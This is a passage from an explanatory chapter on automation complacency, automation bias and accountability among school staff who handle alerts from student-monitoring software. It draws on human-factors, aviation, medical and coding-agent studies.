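# Over-reliance on automated monitoring and the loss of professional judgement, authority and accountability

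## What it means to supervise a machine that monitors people

Many schools use student activity monitoring, software that scans what students write, search for or view on school accounts and devices. When a phrase or picture matches something the software treats as a problem, it sends an alert to a member of staff, who has to decide what to do. That person is what engineers and psychologists call a supervisor, someone who watches an automated system and is responsible for stepping in when it errs. Other names for this role are "overseer" and "human in the loop".

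In an ordinary case, a teacher is in front of a class of thirty when she receives an email alert. Monitoring software has flagged the sentence "I can't do this any more" in a fourteen-year-old's document, and the alert gives the student's name, the sentence and the category "self-harm". The sentence might be about algebra, come from a short story, or mean what it appears to mean. She can open the document, take the student aside, pass the alert to a counsellor, ring home, or close it. She did not choose which phrases trigger an alert, and she cannot see the messages the software did not flag.

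*Hidden Harms* (2022), a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, shows how common her position is. It included 1,008 teachers of grades 6 to 10. Among teachers whose schools used monitoring, 45% received alerts at least weekly and 65% were responsible for following up at least one kind of alert, but only 31% had received guidance on using the system. These figures are self-reported and four years old, but monitoring is still widespread. *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026) cites a survey in which 88% of teachers said their school monitored student activity.

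### From doing the task to watching the machine

Without monitoring software, a teacher who worries about a student starts from something she has noticed herself, such as a change of mood or a remark after class. The software does some of the noticing for her, but she still has to judge what it means. Her job may be harder as a result, even though it looks lighter. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for this, writing about industrial plants and aircraft.

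*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) defines an irony as a set of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Designers who think the operator is unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually the rare and difficult cases, and must also watch the machine handle the rest.

Handling the rare cases takes skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies of plant operators making a simple adjustment. Experienced operators moved the process smoothly to its new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching the automation may have become a novice again, and will probably discover this when the plant is behaving oddly and the job calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge decays too,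 because people retrieve quickly only what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a worry that the supervisors of the early 1980s were relying on what they had learned as manual operators, and that their successors would lack that experience. Supervisors also need to know the current state of the plant. Some manual operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the plant before taking over, but a supervisor responding to an alarm has had no time to do this.

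Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge says that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention to a source on which very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

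A company installs an automatic controller because it makes decisions faster or better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Even an attentive operator cannot follow the calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement the company thought inadequate. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". It is also unpleasant, being "very boring but very responsible". At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

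Bainbridge's paper is five pages of argument built on other people's studies, and its subject is machinery, so not all of it carries over to a school. Two of its claims look weaker there. Bainbridge makes an exception for plants with frequent alarms, whose operators get plenty of practice. A teacher who handles alerts every week may be closer to that exception than to a bored operator on the night shift, at least if she finds out how the cases ended. The "impossible task" arises where a computer can follow fully specified rules, but nobody can fully specify how to tell whether a sentence in a fourteen-year-old's story is a cry for help, and the teacher knows the student. However, a plant operator has instruments that show the state of the process, whereas a teacher cannot see the messages the software did not flag, so her chance of catching a missed case depends on what she sees in person.

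*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's paper, argues that specialists in human performance tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability to eliminate or control, yet few of their own remedies would work without that variation. Variation is useful, for example, when a teacher departs from the alert procedure because she recognises the flagged line from the poem she set that morning.

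The argument has recently been extended to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them, and that long use of automation erodes the critical skills that approval requires. They reject the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan that the user has to keep in mind. A school alert falls somewhere between those cases, since it is short and the teacher can read it, but it concerns a child and somebody has to act on it.

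### Complacency, bias and the errors they produce

Automation complacency means checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually because it has been reliable. Suppose a counsellor used to read a sample of the messages the software had passed as harmless, but stopped after two quiet terms. The counsellor has become complacent if the software still misses serious messages at a rate the sample would have revealed.

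Automation bias means giving a machine's output too much weight relative to other evidence. For example, a form tutor has watched a boy drop his friends since October, but she sets aside what she has seen because a dashboard rates him as low risk.

A teacher makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the system raised no alert, although there were other signs that something was wrong. She makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong alert or recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, she might refer a student for discipline after an alert about the word "gun" in a crime story she had set as homework. Both definitions depend on evidence other than the system's output. If a student gave no outward sign and the software missed a message it should have flagged, the software failed and the teacher made no error of omission.

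Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, connect these errors to two terms from research on warnings. Reliance is taking no action because the system indicates that all is well, and undue reliance produces omissions. Compliance is acting because the system warns, and when undue it produces commissions. They are wary of the word "complacency" because it implies that the operator is at fault when the trouble may lie in the tool. Busy people may also know that an aid is imperfect and depend on it anyway, to save attention for other work. In their study of clinicians reading breast X-rays with software that marked suspicious areas, some readers made more mistakes on some cases with the software than without it, and this could happen even when readers said they mistrusted the tool.

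Complacency and automation bias are hard to distinguish in practice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats them as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. It finds complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one, which fairly describes most classrooms.

### Responsibility, authority, accountability and liability

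After a missed or mistaken alert, people ask who was responsible, which can mean at least four things. Responsibility for a task is the duty to carry it out. Professional authority is the recognised right and practical power to make a decision in one's field and have it stand. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or an order to pay compensation.

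Responsibility, authority, accountability and liability can be divided among the teacher dealing with the flagged sentence, the deputy head and the teacher's employer. School policy may make the teacher responsible for following up the alert but allow only the deputy head to close alerts in the self-harm category. If the teacher handles it badly, she has to answer to the head, and probably to the parents. If the parents sue, local law may make her employer liable instead of her.

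The fullest definition of accountability here comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a professional association, a court or a journalist, and the consequences range from fines and civil remedies to a ruined reputation. Liability is therefore one form of accountability, in which the forum is a court. A vendor that publishes an accuracy figure on its website is being open, but it is not accountable until somebody can question the figure and the vendor may face consequences for its answer. Bovens also observes that French, German, Spanish and Japanese, among other languages, have no exact equivalent of the English distinction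 between responsibility and accountability, so carelessness is not the only reason people confuse the two.

A fair arrangement would give nobody more responsibility than authority, or more authority than they have the ability to use. Ability here includes time and information as well as skill. The survey figures suggest that schools often fail to give teachers the ability they need, with twice as many teachers responsible for alerts as had guidance about them. Teachers' responsibilities include the most serious alerts. Where schools used monitoring to detect mental health crises, 36% of teachers told the Center for Democracy & Technology that following up was their job. The figures don't show how much authority the teachers had or who answers for the software's mistakes. Some philosophers argue that nobody answers for certain harms, a situation they call a responsibility gap.

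### The systems that school staff supervise

School staff may find themselves supervising any of seven kinds of system:

- A web filter takes each request for a web page and either loads the page or blocks it, so that the student sees the result at once and IT staff can usually consult a log.
- Message scanning takes emails, chats and documents on school accounts and produces an alert with the student's name and the flagged text, which goes to administrators, counsellors or teachers.
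- A screen-viewing dashboard takes the live picture from every student's device and displays them all together on the teacher's own screen.
- Exam proctoring software takes webcam video and a record of activity on the computer, and gives the instructor a list of moments that might indicate cheating.
- An AI-writing detector takes a submitted essay and gives the teacher a score for how likely it is that AI wrote some or all of it.
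- Weapon detection takes security-camera images or scanner readings and sends a warning to security staff, and sometimes on to the police.
- Risk scoring takes a student's accumulated online activity and produces a "wellness" or "risk" rating for administrators.

The same vendors often sell several forms of online monitoring. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) reviewed the websites of 14 companies that sell to American schools. Twelve offered scanning of student communications, eleven monitored searches and browsing, and four produced individual scores. Ten said they used AI to flag activity, but only six described having their own staff review the alerts. These are marketing pages and may leave things out. If they are accurate and complete, the first person to read an alert from any of the other eight companies works at the school.

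How much a supervisor can check depends on the system. When a system flags a message, the teacher can open the document and read the sentence in context. A detector that scores a student's writing provides no comparable evidence, so she has to look at drafts or the student's earlier work. A web filter acts before any member of staff has seen the request. Weapon detection leaves little time for checking. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) describes an AI system that identified six real firearms in one district and a similar system in another that mistook a bag of chips for a weapon and brought in the police. A supervisor who pauses to study the picture might spare a student a police response to a false alarm, but the same pause would delay the response to a real gun.

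### From inattention to unclear accountability

The case against relying on such systems rests on a chain of effects. When a system is usually right, its supervisor watches less closely, has little evidence with which to challenge its output, and so defers to it. The supervisor then judges fewer cases unaided and becomes less skilled at judging them. Managers see less reason to let that person overrule the software and write the procedures around its output, which takes away the supervisor's authority. When something goes wrong, the supervisor, the school and the vendor can each blame one of the others.

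Each link needs its own evidence, because proof of one does not establish the next. A school can take away a counsellor's power to close alerts even though the counsellor's judgement is as good as ever. The order may even be reversed, since a teacher who has no say over what happens to an alert has little reason to read it carefully. Researchers can test attention by planting faults and counting how many a supervisor catches. They can test deference by giving wrong advice to people who have the means to see that it is wrong. To test skill, they have to take the tool away and compare performance with what it was before. Evidence about authority can be found in contracts, procedures and records of who overrode what, and evidence about accountability in inquiries, disciplinary hearings and lawsuits.

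## Why people stop watching a system that is usually right

A supervisor's attention can slip because she has been on watch too long, has learned that there is seldom anything to find, or has other work to do. Psychologists have mostly studied these causes separately, using radar displays, X-ray images and flight simulators. No single experiment matches everything school staff do, and how much each cause matters may vary greatly from one task to another.

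### Long watches

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in short, regular steps, roughly one a second. At rare, irregular intervals the pointer moved twice as far, and participants had to respond. Mackworth published the results in 1948, and according to *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*, they showed attention failing after 30 minutes. The radar operators lost about 10 to 15% of their efficiency after half an hour on duty, and the RAF made their shifts much shorter.

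Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and Bainbridge's rough half-hour limit on watching an uneventful display is based on it. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of most tasks, with half of it in the first 15, and earlier when the task is difficult. Researchers disagree about the cause. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) describes one view, that watching is stressful and demanding and people run out of the mental resources for it. Others think watching demands too little, so the mind drifts to something else.

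A detection rate can fall because people have become worse at telling a signal from its absence or because they have become less willing to report one. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) warns that the rate alone does not distinguish the two. Signal detection theory separates them by counting false alarms as well as hits. It measures sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real signals a person reports, F is the share of non-signals they report, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve.

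Suppose a watcher begins with H at 84% and F at 16%, which gives a d′ of about 2. An hour later, H has dropped to 69%. If F has dropped to 7%, d′ is still about 2, so she can tell signals from non-signals as well as before but wants stronger evidence before reporting one. If F has risen to 31%, d′ has halved and she has become worse at telling them apart. A school that counted only missed cases would not know whether to give her a break or ask her to report more of the doubtful ones.

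The school jobs most like Mackworth's test are watching thirty screens on a dashboard through a long lesson, watching live webcam video during an exam, and watching security cameras. A teacher who receives an email alert has not spent a long time watching for problems, because software does the monitoring, so the vigilance decrement explains little of what goes wrong with message alerts.

### Rare targets

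A radiologist's image stays in view until she chooses to move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, so she does not have to catch a brief signal. Yet people searching still images also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images in a simulated baggage-screening task, and varied the share of images that contained a target, known as the prevalence or base rate. When half the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. At a prevalence of 10% they missed 16%, and at 1% they missed 30%. They raised hardly any false alarms. Wolfe's team reasoned that people who keep correctly answering "no" start to give up each search sooner.

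Real prevalence is often lower than any level tested in that experiment. It is well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Very rare targets may also be much harder to find. Players searching for 78 kinds of illegal item in a game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap could be because players had also had less practice at recognising the rarest items.

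People seem to stop watching in large part because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and measured how often their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

Some experiments suggest that the tendency to miss rare targets can be corrected or does not always appear. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), argue that people who seldom see a target learn to answer quickly, and that many of their misses are hasty responses they can correct if given the chance. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, participants, including novices, did not miss lesions more often when they were rarer, though the task may have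 been too easy to show a difference. The evidence for a persistent problem is broader. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites findings of the effect in trained radiologists, American airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, and says that most attempts to reduce it have had little success.

The nearest equivalent in a school is a counsellor reviewing a long run of alerts, or a sample of the messages the software passed as harmless, when hardly any of them are serious. These experiments used pictures, however, and a one-sentence alert leaves little to search. Giving up early should therefore matter less with such an alert, and more when the counsellor has to read a whole document or a month of chat to understand the sentence.

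### Competing work

The best-known experiments on automation complacency study people who are busy with other tasks. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions on a PC-based flight simulator. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

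After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The constant group included people with consistently poor automation as well as people with consistently good automation, which suggests that predictability matters as well as a good record. In a second test, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel tasks, so participants only had to watch the automation. They then caught its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was.

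An earlier result fits that second test. In a 1989 study for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, Thackray and Touchstone expected people doing a simulated air traffic control task to be less alert and detect fewer problems when a computer helped to spot possible conflicts between aircraft. They compared how well people found those conflicts when the computer failed with how well they found them with no computer at all, and the results did not support their expectation. The participants probably had little to do besides monitor, so little else competed for their attention.

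*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also found that automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it. The conclusion about simple practice does not rule out more demanding kinds of training, but a staff meeting at which the head tells everyone to read alerts carefully is unlikely to achieve much.

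A teacher who has to monitor alerts while teaching a class is in much the same position as the participants who also had to fly. A staff member who spends an hour on alerts in a quiet office is closer to the participants who had only one task, and might do the job much better.

### When checking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure is poor evidence of complacency. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, reproduces a passage in which they also complain that the word blames the operator, a complaint Alberdi and colleagues later repeated. An operator with several instruments can look at only one at a time, so even if she divides her time in the best possible way, she will sometimes miss a fault that comes and goes while she is looking elsewhere. To show that she was complacent, a researcher has to work out how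 often she should have looked and show that she looked less often. An operator who checks a reliable machine less than an unreliable one may be using her time well.

*A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* examines how to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and identifies the strategy with the lowest penalty. In that simulation, the best strategy was the same whether the automation was reliable or not. When the model was applied to data from an earlier experiment, participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty. This supports the charge of complacency, at least for that task, but the result depends on the penalties the modellers assigned. Different penalties could justify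 monitoring the automation less.

The reasoning behind the objection can be put as a rule. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the machine has made an error, d is the chance that the check would catch it, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a counsellor is deciding whether to read messages that the software has passed as harmless. All the numbers here are invented. One passed message in 10,000 is serious, she would recognise it half the time, and catching it would avoid harm worth $50,000. The expected benefit of reading a message is 0.0001 × 0.5 × $50,000, or $2.50. Reading takes her 30 seconds, which costs 33 cents at $40 an hour, so she should read. If the vendor improves the software so that only one passed message in 100,000 is serious, the benefit falls to 25 cents and she should stop. By this calculation,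 stopping is reasonable, not careless, even if a serious message later turns up among those she did not read.

The rule treats p and d as separate numbers, but research on rare targets suggests that they move together. If better software makes serious messages ten times rarer, the counsellor will probably recognise a smaller share of them. If d also falls from a half to a quarter, the benefit of a check drops to about 12 cents, a twentieth of what it was. Checking is also the counsellor's main way to estimate p. If she stops reading altogether and a later update makes the software worse, she may go on using the old figure for years. An occasional check can therefore be worth making to estimate the error rate, even when its benefit under the rule is less than its cost.

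A larger problem is that the rule treats costs and losses as though they fell on one person. The 33 cents is the counsellor's time, which may come out of her lunch break, while the $50,000 is harm to a student. If missing a message would only mean an unpleasant meeting for her, equivalent to a loss of, say, $500, her expected benefit from reading is 0.0001 × 0.5 × $500, or 2.5 cents. With the original software, checking is worth more than seven times its cost to the school community but less than a tenth of its cost to her. Most counsellors care about students far more than this calculation assumes, but a school that makes checking costly for its staff and relies on their goodwill should still expect less checking than the students' interests justify.

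The calculation can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Reading thousands of innocent messages intrudes on the students who wrote them, and a teacher who stops to investigate an alert leaves the rest of the class waiting. The 33 cents includes neither harm. So the defence that a supervisor checked less because it was rational is incomplete until someone has said whose burdens and losses were counted. A school that judges whether she was complacent has to count the student's stakes as well as the supervisor's.

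### Supervising a coding agent

The experiments so far involve machines that do one narrow task. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people supervising AI agents that return finished work. They began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI, eight students and four professionals, about times when they had accepted its output without much thought.

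The interviewees described something close to the rule above. They checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, and when the tool had done well before. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Some knew they were doing this, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only when something went wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Several had kept approving commands or telling the agent to fix whatever had failed, without evaluating anything.

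The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated their skill in the programming language Python as intermediate. Each had to use a coding agent to complete six short tasks, writing one function per task. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two it failed the checks visibly, with a comment that pointed to the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that a pass did not guarantee correct code. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done.

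One silent defect was that a function for adding up gym members' bills ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example did not expose this. A participant could find the fault by reading the code, or by entering a charge and an equal refund and noticing that the total was not zero.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures but found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). The rate varied widely by defect, from nine of 12 people for the billing fault to one of 12 for a fault that merged back-to-back classes into one. Confidence was a poor guide to whether participants had fixed the defect, since they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it. Time was a better guide. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where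 they did not. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat informative, but only when compared with their own usual rating. The 16 participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point more thorough on the task they got right.

Very few of the misses came from doing nothing. In 65 of the 71 cases the participant did more than run the required check. In 23 cases the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 cases the participant examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those this produced evidence that exposed the defect. Of those 35 participants, five did not understand what the evidence meant, four recognised the defect but failed to fix it, and 26 succeeded. Two other defects were found in other ways.

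More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident. People who often handed multi-step work to an AI agent were not measurably better at catching its mistakes than people who seldom did.

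Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. They checked no more often in the second round, but they recognised more of the defects when they did check, and their checks seem to have been better aimed. Practice at this kind of task may account for some of the gain. A visible failure also seemed to make participants more attentive, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. Across the whole experiment, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

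The agent in this experiment was wrong in four of the six tasks, so a long run of good work cannot explain the misses. They look more like the result of treating a passed check as proof. The rational-checking argument cannot explain all of them either. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not deserve much effort, which is a sensible reason to check less. But a person who knowingly checks less should be unsure whether the work is right, and in most of the failed cases the participant was confident. These participants had misjudged the chance of an error, and correctly weighing effort against stakes does not make up for that.

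Some of this probably applies to other supervisory jobs. In a school, the equivalent of a passed check is a "low risk" rating or the absence of an alert. Staff can read either as evidence that a student is well, when it shows only that the software detected none of the signs it checks for. Activity is also weak evidence of supervision. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing in the cases where they resolved the defect, against 43% in the cases where they did not, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A log showing that a teacher opened an alert, clicked through three screens and closed it is little evidence that she considered what the student had written. The results on experience suggest that knowing the student may help her more than knowing the dashboard, though nobody has tested this.

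The 39% rate can't be applied to teachers, because it comes from six particular defects in short exercises, and even within the experiment the rate ranged from 8% to 75%. The programmers also had advantages that a teacher lacks. They worked on one thing at a time, with written requirements, and could run the code as often as they liked. A teacher can ask a student what a sentence meant, but the student may not want to tell her. The programmers also learned after three tasks which of their solutions were wrong, while a teacher who closes an alert may never learn whether she was wrong to close it.

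## Why people accept a machine's wrong verdict, and when they do not

A supervisor may accept a machine's wrong output even after looking at it and having the means to see the error. In some experiments most people follow wrong advice, while in others they resist it, or reject advice that was right.

### Trusting the computer over the gauges

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a classic experiment in 1999, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the gauges and the map were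 always right but that the aid could be wrong.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of those six, compared with 3% for students without it. At six other events the aid gave a wrong recommendation, which the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 65% of the time. Only one student never followed a wrong recommendation, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

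The 65% figure has no comparison group, because students without the aid received no recommendations, and some students might have pressed a wrong button anyway. But students without the aid responded correctly to 84 of the 100 events, so ordinary slips can't explain most of the 65%. Students with the aid responded correctly to 89, so it helped on average, even though it led people into mistakes they would seldom have made without it.

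Professional pilots have also acted on a machine's false warning. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check, yet almost every pilot shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire.

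### Doctors given faulty advice

Most of the recent experiments are medical. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one from 2023 in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

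Those radiologists saw a suggestion whether they wanted one or not. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors could choose whether to consult one. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual reference sources. Half had access to ChatGPT's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

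Three physicians marked each answer without knowing which group it came from, looking at the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, against 73.3% for doctors given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

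These averages probably understate what happened when a doctor read a wrong recommendation. Half of the flawed group's cases contained no error, so if the damage was confined to the other half, it came to about 28 points per case. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice was worse than none. An experiment with 223 healthcare professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did make that comparison. Correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect support lowered accuracy below what professionals achieved without AI.

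Doctors can go on trusting a machine's wrong verdict even when their patients' results contradict it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with an AI system that wrongly divided fictitious patients into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. Physicians treated a series of patients and kept trusting the classification, although the results they saw were enough to show that the two groups responded alike. In a second experiment, the treatment had no effect on any patient, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

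### Why the machine's answer prevails

People often see a machine's answer before they have formed their own, and it then becomes the starting point for their judgement, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which both physicians and the public deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before judging for themselves. The physicians deferred especially strongly when an AI-written explanation came first. School alerts usually work this way, with the teacher reading the category "self-harm" before the flagged sentence or at the same moment, so she does not judge the sentence on its own first.

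A machine can also seem more expert than the person checking it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in six experiments that members of the public gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that when trainee radiologists changed their confidence in a reading but not the reading itself, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Organisations can behave in the same way. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because of a faulty accounting system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, regard this as automation bias, since people found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software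 was faulty.

People do not have to think highly of a machine to follow it. The students in the 1999 experiment believed that the aid gave wrong directions about 18% of the time, three times the true rate, yet they still followed most of its wrong directions. Those who thought it erred most often did make fewer mistakes. Skitka's later studies suggest that the students had not bothered to check. In one, seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported that one engine was on fire while its gauges indicated that the other was failing, and chose which engine to turn off. They could see both sources and knew how reliable each was. On average they showed no preference for the computer and went with whichever source was more reliable. If people respected computers more than gauges, they should have favoured the computer here too.

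Participants made this decision on paper, with no other work to do, so the result does not rule out the other explanation altogether. In later laboratory work, some people who followed bad advice had looked at the information that contradicted it, but either discounted it or did not take it in. But effort clearly matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, and Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that deference is most dangerous when the task is demanding, time is short and the system seems authoritative. Yet in another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, neither an instruction to verify the aid's directions nor the word "Verify" beside each one made a difference. Students who were taught about errors of omission and commission by name followed fewer wrong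 directions, 2.6 out of six compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but missed just as many events that the aid did not announce.

The remaining explanation is that agreeing feels safer. A teacher who passes on a false alert has followed procedure, but one who closes a real alert is responsible for that decision. The evidence for this explanation is more mixed. In the 1999 experiment, students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. In Skitka's scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant, people tended to favour whichever source recommended action, computer or gauges, particularly when inaction could be disastrous. Alerts nearly always call for action, so a teacher with this tendency would appear to defer to the software even if she had no special regard for it. Yet making people answer for their decisions can reduce automation bias, presumably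 because they expect to have to explain themselves. Fear of blame may lead a teacher to check alerts if her school would accept a good reason for closing one, and simply to comply if it would not.

### People who reject good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice in favour of human judgement, even with evidence that the machine is more accurate. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research and reports that it often begins after people see the machine make a mistake, and that they rely on the machine even less after seeing it repeat the mistake. Some people knowingly give up accuracy to gain some control over the result.

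Rejecting a correct machine verdict can be as harmful as accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of doctors looking for disease in the gullet, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI agreed with it. Logg and colleagues found that professional forecasters relied on an algorithm's advice less than the public did and were less accurate as a result.

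De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the kind of task partly determines which mistake people make. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a right answer that a person could in principle know, and aversion in forecasting, such as predicting how well applicants will do on an MBA course. If that holds in schools, the same counsellor might be too ready to accept an alert about something a student has written and too ready to dismiss a score for how likely the student is to drop out.

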